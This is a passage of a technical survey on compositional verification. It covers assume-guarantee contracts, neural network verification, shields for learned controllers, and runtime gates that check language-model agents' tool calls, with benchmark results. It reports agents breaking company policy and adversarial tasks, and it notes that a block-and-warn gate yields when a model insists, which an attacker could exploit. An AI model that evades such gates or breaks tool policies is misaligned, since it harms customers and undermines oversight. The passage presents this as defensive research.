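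In general, there are two elimination problems. Let p be the internal signals, φ the formula to rewrite, and Γ the context, meaning everything known from the neighbouring contract.

- For an assumption, the exact answer is ∀p.(Γ → φ), the weakest condition on visible signals that ensures φ for every possible behaviour of p.
- For a guarantee, the exact answer is ∃p.(Γ ∧ φ), the strongest statement about visible signals that follows from φ and the context.

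With temporal formulas, the exact condition may not be in GR(1) form. Suppose that an internal signal p occurs infinitely often, and that the assumption to rewrite requires p and a visible signal s to occur together infinitely often. The exact condition on s is ◇□s, "from some point on, s always holds", because if s were false infinitely often, p might occur only at those moments. GR(1) does not allow ◇□s as an assumption. The algorithm of Narter and colleagues here gives □s, "s always holds", which is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

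Exact elimination with automata is possible, but the "for all" case requires complementing a Büchi automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. Narter and colleagues therefore accept inexact results, as long as the errors never produce a false guarantee. A composed contract may assume too much or guarantee too little, and a quotient may demand too much of the missing component. They restrict the formulas to a fixed number of "next" operators, so each condition covers a finite window of steps. Ordinary algorithms for non-temporal formulas can then eliminate the variables separately from the initial conditions, the safety rules and each liveness condition.

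They proved that the method is sound and compared it with an independent checker on 8,000 small random problems of each kind, finding no unsound results. Among nontrivial problems, the answer was exact in 35% of cases for assumptions and 79% for guarantees.

Pacti could not process the refund example as written. It rejects a two-way connection if either component's assumptions constrain a signal that the other supplies, and the gate's assumption constrains ver and fail. This rule excludes the pair that never acts, but it also excludes harmless cases like the gate and the service, where only one contract depends on the other.

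### Cost compared with automata

Narter and colleagues compared their method with exact elimination using Spot, a standard automata library. The table gives median times in seconds for eliminating signals from an assumption.

| What varies | Value | GR(1) method | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness conditions in the assumption | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| | 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| | 4 | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| | 5 | 0.23 | 62 |
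| | 6 | 0.28 | Over the limit |
| Signals to eliminate | 2 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| | 4 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| | 6 | 20 | 0.90 |
| | 7 | 137 | 7.8 |
| | 8 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

The automata method slows down sharply as liveness conditions are added because of the complementation, which produces an automaton with 122,254 states for five conditions. The GR(1) method's time grows in proportion to the number of conditions, but rises steeply with the number of Boolean signals to eliminate. Eliminating real-valued signals takes much less time. In a separate test family with up to eight of them, the method always took less than 0.8 seconds.

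The comparison puts automata at a disadvantage because Narter and colleagues designed these problems to make complementation computationally demanding. They did so after testing a first set of small problems, on which the automata were 4 to 17 times faster. The automata results are also exact, whereas the GR(1) result was stricter than necessary in all 15 cases they checked. An engineer with few liveness conditions would do better with automata, as long as the next tool accepts an automaton instead of a formula.

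### An emergency-braking system

Narter and colleagues' main case study is a car that slows down for obstacles. It has three components in a chain, and each time step lasts one second.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The distance d to the obstacle is at most 30 m; the "urgent" signal is on up to 10 m and "warning" from 10 to 15 m; clear conditions return infinitely often | It commands a speed and a mode (moving, decelerating or stopped) suited to the distance |
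| Vehicle | Commands are between 0 and 6 m/s and fit the mode, with at least 2 m/s for "moving"; the mode is "moving" infinitely often | The speed one step later is within 0.5 m/s of the command |
| Clearance prediction | Nothing | The predicted clearance is d minus the distance covered in one second |

Pacti composed the three contracts and eliminated the command, the three modes and the speed. The result bounds the predicted clearance in terms of d alone. The clearance is between d − 0.5 and d metres in urgent conditions, between 0.8d − 0.5 and d in warning conditions, and between 0.8d − 0.5 and 0.9d + 0.5 in clear conditions.

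The composed contract also assumes that the obstacle is at least 20 m away in clear conditions, which none of the three original contracts assumes. The supervisor treats any distance d beyond 15 m as clear and may then command any speed from d/10 to d/5. At 16 m, for example, it may command 1.6 m/s, but the vehicle assumes at least 2 m/s when moving. The two components are therefore compatible only if the distance is never between 15 and 20 m. Testing each component against its own contract would not have revealed this conflict.

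Narter and colleagues also computed a quotient to find out what any supervisor for this vehicle must do. Their target for the system limits the next speed to d − 1 m/s, so that the car stays at least one metre from the obstacle, and requires a speed of at least 1.5 m/s infinitely often in clear conditions. Since the vehicle's speed can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s, the quotient limits the command to d − 1.5 m/s and requires a command of at least 2 m/s infinitely often in clear conditions. It also includes the vehicle's own rules about commands. They used Pacti to confirm that the existing supervisor meets this contract under the target's assumptions, which again exclude distances between 15 and 20 m. Computing the composition and the quotient took 0.93 seconds.

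### Assumptions at the boundary

Pacti correctly derived that the system needs the distance to stay out of the range from 15 to 20 m, but a car driving towards a stationary obstacle cannot avoid that range. Composition cannot show this because the contracts treat d as an outside input and do not connect the car's speed to the next distance. Suppose we add that connection by setting the next distance equal to the predicted clearance. In clear conditions the car keeps moving, so at some step the distance first falls below 20 m. The previous distance was at least 20 m, so the lower bound of 0.8d − 0.5 puts the new distance at 15.5 m or more. The car therefore always enters the excluded range, and the composed contract guarantees nothing about that approach.

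Most of the numbers in the case study are illustrative, and this conflict is easy to fix. Between 15 and 20 m, the supervisor's rules allow commands of 3 m/s, so a supervisor that never commands less than 2 m/s while moving would meet the vehicle's requirements and remove the need for the assumption. But someone has to notice that the assumption is false, because the algebra treats "the obstacle is never 17 m away" the same way as "the database replies".

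Composing contracts moves assumptions to the system's boundary but cannot ensure that they hold. The shop can obtain a guarantee from the database's operator, but that contract will assume working disks and power. No supplier can guarantee that customers keep their passwords secret. A later section considers such assumptions about users and outside tools.

A contract also does not show that a particular program implements it. The gate and the identity service each need their own proof. Such proofs can be difficult for components that contain neural networks, as the next section shows. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) treats contracts for learned components as documentation of what engineers expect, not as guarantees by themselves. The shop can give the refund system's language model the contract (true, true), which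 assumes nothing and guarantees nothing. Composing it with the gate's contract leaves the gate's contract unchanged.

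## Components that contain a trained neural network

The refund gate relies on an identity service to send ver only for the genuine customer. Suppose the service uses a neural network to compare a selfie with the photo on an identity card. To discharge the gate's assumption, the developers would have to prove that the network outputs "same person" only when both pictures show the same person. Nobody can write that condition as a formula about pixels, so the developers have no formal statement to prove.

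A trained neural network is hard to verify partly because it has so many possible inputs. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu calculated that a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each, which makes 256^1,800,000 possible pictures. They add that researchers disagree on how to define correctness formally for such a network. Engineers train networks on labelled examples because they can recognise a pedestrian but cannot state the rule they use. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. A life-size photo of a pedestrian on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a real pedestrian, so no formula about a single picture gets both cases right. The same problem arises with text, because whether a customer's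 complaint is true depends on facts outside the message.

Engineers can still obtain guarantees for a system that contains such a network. They can work out what the rest of the system needs from the network's outputs, or they can add a verified component that overrides dangerous actions. They can also prove some properties of the network itself, but these are much narrower.

### What a verifier can prove about a network

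Some networks have inputs that engineers can write rules about. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses small networks with five numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. For networks that read images, the usual property is local robustness. Given a known picture x and a small number ε, it requires that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each colour value

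The leading verifiers work layer by layer, computing bounds on each neuron's output that hold for all pictures in this region. If the bounds show that the correct label always gets the highest score, the property holds. If they are too loose to show this, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain neuron is active, and computes bounds for each case.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far neural network verification scales. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. Three tools solved all 186 instances for ACAS Xu, whose networks have about 13,000 parameters. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 80% of 200 instances and 63% of 60 instances that the proposer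 had selected to include many hard ones. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and some of its properties let only a single pixel change. One benchmark used two vision transformers, which are image classifiers that share their basic architecture with language models. Its proposers had shrunk them to at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Language models with billions of parameters are far larger than any network in the competition.

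Robustness also comes with lower accuracy. One network, trained to be robust on small photos in ten classes, labelled 83.5% of the test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the test photos, a verifier proved that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Each of these proofs covers only a small region around a labelled picture, so they do not show how the network behaves on unforeseen inputs. Fog can change most pixels by far more than 8 levels, and a new street scene lies outside every verified region. Local robustness also does not imply correctness, because a network that mislabels the original picture may mislabel the whole region in the same way.

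The verifier is part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct. On the main set of benchmarks, eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Many verifiers also model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

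Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed combining robustness proofs with a proof about the whole system. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds if a traffic light is red. They split this requirement into two contracts. In the first, the braking system and the vehicle guarantee a stop within three seconds whenever the network outputs "red". In the second, the network guarantees the correct label for every image in a verified region. Together, the contracts prove the requirement for images in those regions. For all other images, a run-time guard has to trigger a fail-safe action, which could happen most of the time with a real camera.

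### Deriving what the rest of the system needs

The 2018 proposal left open which properties of the network the system actually needs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, answer this by analysing the system without the network. They divide it into a conventional part, consisting of the controller and a model of the vehicle's movement, and a learned part, consisting of the camera and the network. The method then has five steps:

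1. Check that the conventional part is safe if every estimate of the vehicle's position is correct. Any failure at this stage is a fault in the controller or the vehicle model.
2. Remove the camera and the network, and let the estimates take any value at any step. Mark the states that violate the safety property as errors.
3. Work backwards from the errors. A state also counts as an error if the system can move from it to an error before the next estimate arrives.
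4. Merge the states that the same sequence of estimates can lead to, because an observer who sees only estimates cannot tell them apart. A merged state is an error if any of its members is.
5. Delete the error states. The remaining automaton accepts the sequences of estimates that keep the system safe.

This automaton is the weakest assumption on the network's outputs. Any camera and network that satisfy it keep the system safe, and it is no stricter than necessary, given the information available to the observer. In synthesis, a single weakest assumption may not exist because the component is still to be chosen, but here the controller is already fixed.

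An observer who also knows the vehicle's true position can use a more permissive assumption, since step 4 then merges fewer states. But the system uses a network because it has no access to the true position. If the estimates contain too little information, the method may classify every sequence of them as unsafe.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

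The coarsest model has three positions (left, centre, right) and three headings (left, straight, right), which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. Suppose the aircraft is centred and heading straight, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up on the right, heading right. Only a left turn is now safe, and only three estimates produce one:

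| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes |
| Right | Straight | No, but harmless |
| Centre | Right | No, but harmless |

The analysis therefore also produces a specification for testing the network on single pictures. When a picture shows the aircraft on the right and heading right, the network must give one of these three answers. This rule is less strict than requiring the correct answer. The project's industry partner uses such rules to help write requirements for the network.

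The weakest assumption for this model has seven states, while the conventional part has 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the conventional part has 92,709. The computation then takes 82 seconds. The size of the network does not affect this computation.

The assumption has only seven states, partly because the model of the aircraft is deterministic. The estimates determine the commands, which determine how the aircraft moves from a known starting point. A monitor can therefore calculate the true position from the estimates alone, and the seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. A network that always reports "centre, straight", whatever the camera shows, would satisfy the assumption, because an aircraft that goes straight in this model never drifts. If the model included wind, one sequence of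 estimates could lead to several positions, and the assumption would be stricter.

At run time, a monitor follows the automaton and aborts the operation when it receives an estimate that the automaton does not allow. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violates either safety limit with this monitor. Aborting is a reasonable response on a taxiway, where the aircraft can brake, but it would not be enough in flight.

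To find out how often the monitor would intervene, the team ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it confused one position with another. In their published model, when the aircraft is on the left, the network outputs "centre" 68% of the time. The probability that the assumption fails at some point tends to 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. For example, if each step had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the assumption, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps would be about 63%.

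### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

The monitor gives a worst-case guarantee that holds for every sequence of estimates as long as the aircraft behaves like its model. The estimate of how often the monitor intervenes is probabilistic and requires the additional assumption that pictures taken in operation come from the same distribution as the 11,108 test images.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters for the same aircraft. They sorted the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft, without a monitor, deviates too far from the centre line within 40 steps, taking the worst case over starting distributions in which it is centred and straight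 with a probability of at least 0.9.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for darkness. It would be correct only if the lighting at each step were drawn at random in the same proportions as in the dataset, and lighting on a real taxiway does not vary that way.

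Separate models for each condition help, but an expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative images of each. Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. If every stretch of 20 steps has an error probability of at most ε, given a constraint on the aircraft's position that each stretch preserves, then k stretches have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. Within each stretch, their model draws each estimate independently, given the aircraft's state and the lighting. But consecutive camera images look alike, so a misleading patch of tarmac could cause the same error many times in a row.

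Conformal prediction bounds the next error without modelling the distribution of errors. It sorts N measured errors and uses the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound. With 99 measurements and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest, and the next error stays below it with a probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely.

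Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that worst-case bounds on a neural network's error may be impossible to obtain without unrealistic assumptions. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, they combine probabilistic error bounds with worst-case analysis of the vehicle. They divide the vehicle's possible states into M regions and compute an error bound for each, with a failure probability of at most α/M. The errors then stay within the bounds throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. A conventional tool computes every state the vehicle can reach while the errors stay within the bounds.

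The calibration runs must be independent and use the same controller as the deployed system. If engineers later add a monitor that changes the vehicle's route, the network receives different inputs, and the old measurements no longer support the guarantee. Other probabilistic methods assume a particular kind of disturbance. *SAVER* (2024) tests TaxiNet with Gaussian noise on every pixel and finds that the aircraft cannot get within one metre of the centre line with 90% probability. This result does not apply to glare or snow.

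*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events. They are even weaker against an attacker. If the identity service's network wrongly accepts 1% of randomly paired strangers, an impostor who can try many pictures and keep the most successful one may get through far more often, because the impostor's pictures do not come from the distribution that the developers measured. A worst-case guarantee would cover the impostor, but it requires the specification of "same person" that nobody can write.

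### Correcting the network's estimates

A perception contract describes how wrong a network may be in each situation. For a true state x, it gives a set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions, where R is a set of safe states that the system should never leave:

- Conformance: for every state in R and every weather and lighting condition considered, the network's output is in M(x).
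- Correctness: for every state in R and every output in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in R.

Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the vehicle model, but they can only test conformance on data, because it concerns the network and the real world. The contract separates this empirical part of the argument from the proof. Many published guarantees do not state the empirical part explicitly. In the literature covered by *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), perception assumptions appear less often with safety guarantees than with claims about feasibility and performance.

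The true state is unknown at run time, so Miao and colleagues' method uses the contract in reverse to infer which states could have produced the network's output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states. For example, if the network reports a car 30 metres ahead but the true distance in fog could be anything from 18 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if the car were 18 metres away.

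They tested this in a driving simulator on 45 scenarios in which an adaptive cruise control had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance. The sets of possible states, which they had learned from data with another neural network, did not always contain the true state.

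### Shields

A network that chooses actions allows a simpler approach, because an action often has a clear meaning even when the image it is based on does not. A shield is a synthesized component that replaces an untrusted component's unsafe actions with safe ones. Bloem and others proposed the idea in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. In both cases, the safety guarantee holds even during training, when the learner still makes many mistakes.

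The shield comes from a synthesis game in which the system only has to stay safe. It accepts an action only if every possible response of the environment leads to another winning state, so it can intervene before a violation is near. For example, it would brake a car heading for a cliff while the car can still stop.

For example, a tank must always contain between 1 and 9 units of water. At each step, a learned controller opens or shuts a valve. The valve adds 1 or 2 units if open and none if shut, and the outflow removes 0 or 1.

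| Level | Next level if open | Next level if shut | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | Forces the valve open |
| 2 to 7 | At most 9 | At least 1 | Accepts either action |
| 8 | 8 to 10 | 7 to 8 | Forces the valve shut |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 9 | Forces the valve shut |

Every level from 1 to 9 has at least one safe action, so the tank never overflows or runs dry. The proof holds whatever the learned controller does, whether it was trained to save energy or chooses at random. The shield also interferes as little as possible, overriding an action only when that action could break the rule.

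Suppose the outflow can reach 2. At level 1, even an open valve may add only 1 unit while 2 flow out, which empties the tank, so level 1 is no longer safe. Level 2 is not safe either, because the water can fall to level 1 even with the valve open. By the same argument, no level up to 9 is safe. No shield exists for this tank, because the environment can lower the water by at least one unit in each step whatever the valve does. With a pump that always adds 2 units when the valve is open, a shield would exist. It would force the valve open at levels 1 and 2 and shut at 8 and 9.

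The shield's design also assumes that the exact water level is available. If a network reads the level from a camera picture, its errors become part of the environment. If the reading can be wrong by up to 3 units and the outflow is the original one, a shield that opens the valve at readings up to 4 and shuts it at 5 or more still keeps the tank safe, but it leaves the learned controller no choice. With an error of up to 4 units, a reading of 5 could mean any level from 1 to 9, and neither opening nor shutting the valve is safe at every level in that range. A shield that uses only the latest reading therefore needs a network that has been checked to be accurate to within 3 units.

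### When the shield's model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield's model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. The model can be coarse and leave out anything irrelevant to safety. But if the real tank can have an outflow of 2 and the model omits it, the model is not conservative and the proof does not apply to the real tank.

Several recent methods relax this requirement. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the environment's probabilities as uncertain and constructs shields that always leave at least one permitted action in every environment within the stated uncertainty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes shields that limit the probability of an accident instead of excluding accidents. In one test, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava and slips with a probability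 of 0.1. The shield's threshold determines how far the agent stays from the lava. Such a shield could still be useful for the tank if outflows of 2 were rare and their probability were known.

In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the system monitors the shield's assumptions and repairs the specification when one fails. In the tank example, a drop of 2 units with the valve shut would immediately show that the assumption is false. Repair could not restore the original guarantee, because no shield can provide it at that outflow. The system would need a stronger pump or a weaker safety rule.

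In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) argues that the assumptions behind current methods fail in open-ended settings. Each of these methods needs an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, needs fully known dynamics, or does not scale to large problems. Delgrange's example is a warehouse robot that learns its own model of the building. After training mostly in the main corridor, it finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never encountered use the same route. Delgrange proposes that a verifier track how reliable the model is in each area and mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there.

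## Enforcing rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A gate can enforce safety rules on an agent's tool calls without any proof about the model, just as a shield does for a learned controller. But a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and for tool calls there is often no safe replacement. If a call needs an email address that the customer has not given, the gate cannot supply one, so it can only refuse the call and wait for the model to propose something else.

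### From proposed call to verdict

A tool call is structured text containing a tool's name and its arguments, for example get_order_details with an order number. The model writes this text, and ordinary software around the model extracts it and runs the tool. The gate works between these two steps:

1. The software passes the proposed call to the gate.
2. The gate looks up what its rules refer to, which may include earlier calls, their results and current data such as the owner of an order.
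3. It evaluates the rules as if the call were the next step of the trace.
4. If the rules permit the call, the tool runs and the gate records the call and its result. Otherwise the tool never receives the call, and the model usually gets an error message.

Enforcing a rule about the sequence of tool calls requires the history of earlier events in the session. One such rule is "authenticate the customer before reading an order". An agent may propose the same call, with the same order number, in two sessions, but after the customer has authenticated in one and before in the other. The rule permits the call only in the first session. A filter that reads only the current call has to treat both the same way, so it either blocks authenticated customers or discloses orders to users who haven't authenticated.

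The gate can store a summary instead of the full history. One bit was enough for the refund gate, but if the authenticated customer must also own the order, the gate has to store which user the lookup returned and compare that user with the order's owner in the shop's database.

### Rules as logical formulas

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has five basic forms of rule:

| Form | Requirement | Example |
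|---|---|---|
| Before | Every call to A follows an earlier call to B | Authenticate before reading an order |
| After | Every call to A precedes a later call to B | Close every file that was opened |
| Seq | A call to A and a later call to B both occur | Use a resource, then dispose of it |
| Forall | Every call to A meets a condition | Never delete the root directory |
| Exists | Some call to A meets a condition | Create a certain resource |

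Conditions can compare arguments, refer to the results of earlier calls, and read current data through functions that the tools' developers supply. For the refund policy in the first section, such a function compares the proposed payment method with the shop's records.

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, in which variables can range over the positions of a trace. In simplified form, the authentication rule becomes

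∀t. (tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃t′ < t. (tool(t′) = find_user_id ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))))

Under this formula, whenever the agent reads an order, an earlier lookup must have returned the order's owner. A second formula lists the calls and results so far, with the proposed call at the end. Agent-C joins the two formulas with "and" and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for a complete trace that makes both true.

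If the first call of a session reads an order, Agent-C rejects it. The rule requires an earlier lookup, but there is no earlier position in the trace, so no trace satisfies both formulas. After a successful lookup that returned the order's owner, a trace satisfying both formulas exists and the call may run.

The solver checks whether some continuation of the trace obeys the rules. Requiring every continuation to obey them would be too strict, because the agent could always propose a bad call later. For Before and Forall rules, stopping is one safe continuation. Enforcing After rules is harder. When an agent opens a file, the solver permits the call because it finds a continuation in which the agent closes the file, but nothing makes the agent follow that continuation. As with the consistent but unrealizable refund rules, a good trace can exist even if the component cannot bring it about.

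Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules so far, it still complies after adding any tool call that Agent-C returns. This holds because Agent-C returns a call only after the solver has found a compliant trace, except for a harmless call that records an error and that no rule mentions. A second theorem covers whole sessions, but only if they end normally. If the model tries to stop while a file is still open, the session ends in an error state instead.

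The theorems also assume that no other process changes the tools' data. If two agents work on one database, the owner or status of an order could change between the check and the call. To make this assumption true, a shop would need to lock the record or run the check and the call in a single transaction.

### Generating another call

After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another one. For open-weight models, whose parameters are public, Agent-C can return to the point where the model chose the tool and sample again with a penalty against the same violation. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities that their models assign to possible next tokens (short units of text), so for these models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. If no call complies within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at its next step.

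Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Returning to an earlier point had a success rate of 42.1% on retail tasks and 39.3% on airline tasks, compared with 36.5% and 36.7% for prompting again. Every run obeyed the rules under both methods. Prompting again used more than twice as many output tokens on airline tasks.

One retail run shows how a rejection can help. The customer wanted to exchange two tea kettles, and Qwen3-8B first proposed reading the order without authentication. After the rejection, it looked up the customer by name and postcode and then completed the exchange.

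### Results for retail and airline agents

The experiments use τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's reservation.

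Conformance is the share of runs that obey the policy. Utility here is a safe success rate, the share of runs that complete the task while obeying the policy.

Over all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. On the 165 ordinary tasks, Kamath and colleagues report that the safe success rate rose from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%. The two domains differ considerably:

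| Model | Ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Without Agent-C, Claude broke the policy in 30% of ordinary airline runs. With Agent-C, it broke the policy in none, but the share of runs that completed the task while obeying the policy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The share that obeyed the policy but failed the task doubled, from 28% to 56%. In retail, more than half of the increase in runs that obeyed the policy came from runs that also completed the task.

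On the adversarial retail tasks, Agent-C reduced the share of runs in which the model carried out the customer's forbidden goal to zero, from 29% for Claude and 4% for GPT-5.

Smaller models gained more from Agent-C. The safe success rate for Qwen3-8B on retail tasks rose from 11.3% to 42.1%. A competing guardrail had a higher safe success rate than Agent-C only with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, reached 38.7% there, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C, but 21% of AgentSpec's runs broke the policy. Agent-C also increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B to 480 seconds, from 333 seconds without a guardrail.

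If the scoring uses the same rules as the gate, the 100% figure follows from the theorem and mainly confirms that the implementation works. The safe success rates are more informative because no theorem implies them.

### Three other designs

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses rules such as "every file the agent reads is eventually written back" in a version of temporal logic for finite traces that can also refer to data. The same rules can gate calls, score completed runs and provide a reward for training. When gating a call, AgentLTL checks the trace up to that proposed call. It checks liveness rules, such as the one about files, only after the run ends.

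The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so an average of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of runs obeyed every rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. They compared two ways of responding to a violation:

- "Block-and-warn" blocks the call and sends a warning, but lets the same call through if the model repeats it.
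- "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn raised the average score for five of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.596 to 0.867. It lowered the scores of the other two, which had the highest scores without enforcement. Soft-block lowered the scores of three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell to 0.530, because a run that ends early cannot carry out the remaining steps. Block-and-warn helped more on average, but it cannot guarantee that the rules are followed, because a model can override it by insisting. Elkoussy and Perez report that models rarely did so, but an attacker who controls what the model reads could try to make it insist.

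They also trained a four-billion-parameter model, using the compliance score as half of the reward. On the full benchmark, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78. Training can therefore improve the proposals themselves, which a gate cannot do.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, as in Tony Hoare's 1969 program logic. It keeps a table of trusted facts that summarizes the history. A tool may run only if the table satisfies its precondition, and a result enters the table only if it satisfies the postcondition. Every fact added during a run has therefore passed a check, but that check is only as reliable as the postcondition written for the tool.

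Rejecting a tool call's result does not undo the call. If a payment tool sends the money and then returns a malformed receipt, ToolGate discards the receipt, and the agent may pay again because the table contains no record of the first payment. Rules against irreversible harm therefore belong in the precondition, which ToolGate checks before the call.

On MCP-Universe, a benchmark built from real-world tools, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% before execution and 11.8% afterwards. Made-up values accounted for 8.4% of all calls. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate on this benchmark was:

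| Version of ToolGate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

These figures measure task success, not policy violations. They show that checks can help an agent finish its work, because many of the calls the checks block would have failed anyway or filled the agent's memory with useless results.

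*VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy program and formal constraints from a description of the agent and a security request in ordinary language. Before deployment, a verifier proves that the program satisfies the constraints. During operation, the program checks each proposed action, and a violation can end the task, block the action or start a discussion with the agent about a new plan. The proof does not cover errors in translating the request into constraints, which the next section discusses.

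| System | When the check takes place | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Before each call | Some continuation of the trace obeys all rules |
| AgentLTL | Before each call, and at the end for "eventually" rules | The call violates no rule that can be decided so far |
| ToolGate | Before and after each call | The trusted facts permit the call, and its result is valid |
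| VeriGuard | Once for the policy program, which then checks each action | The program meets its constraints and permits the action |

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results on the same τ-bench tasks. They tested two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. Some runs used the model alone. In the others, the same model served as a planner, an actor that proposes calls, and a verifier that approves or rejects them. In one version of this three-role setup, the verifier's prompt also contained the company's safety rules.

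| Model | Tasks | Success, model alone | Safe success, model alone | Success with rule-based verifier | Safe success with rule-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier without the explicit rules did slightly better for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, with a safe success rate of 5.3%. Every other setting stayed below 5%. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra tokens used by the versions with a verifier, which needed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many as those without one.

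### Why the two studies disagree

Safe success rates were just as low without the verifier, so the verifier was not the cause. GLM-4-9B completed only about 5% of retail tasks, safely or not, so its safe success rate could not be higher than that.

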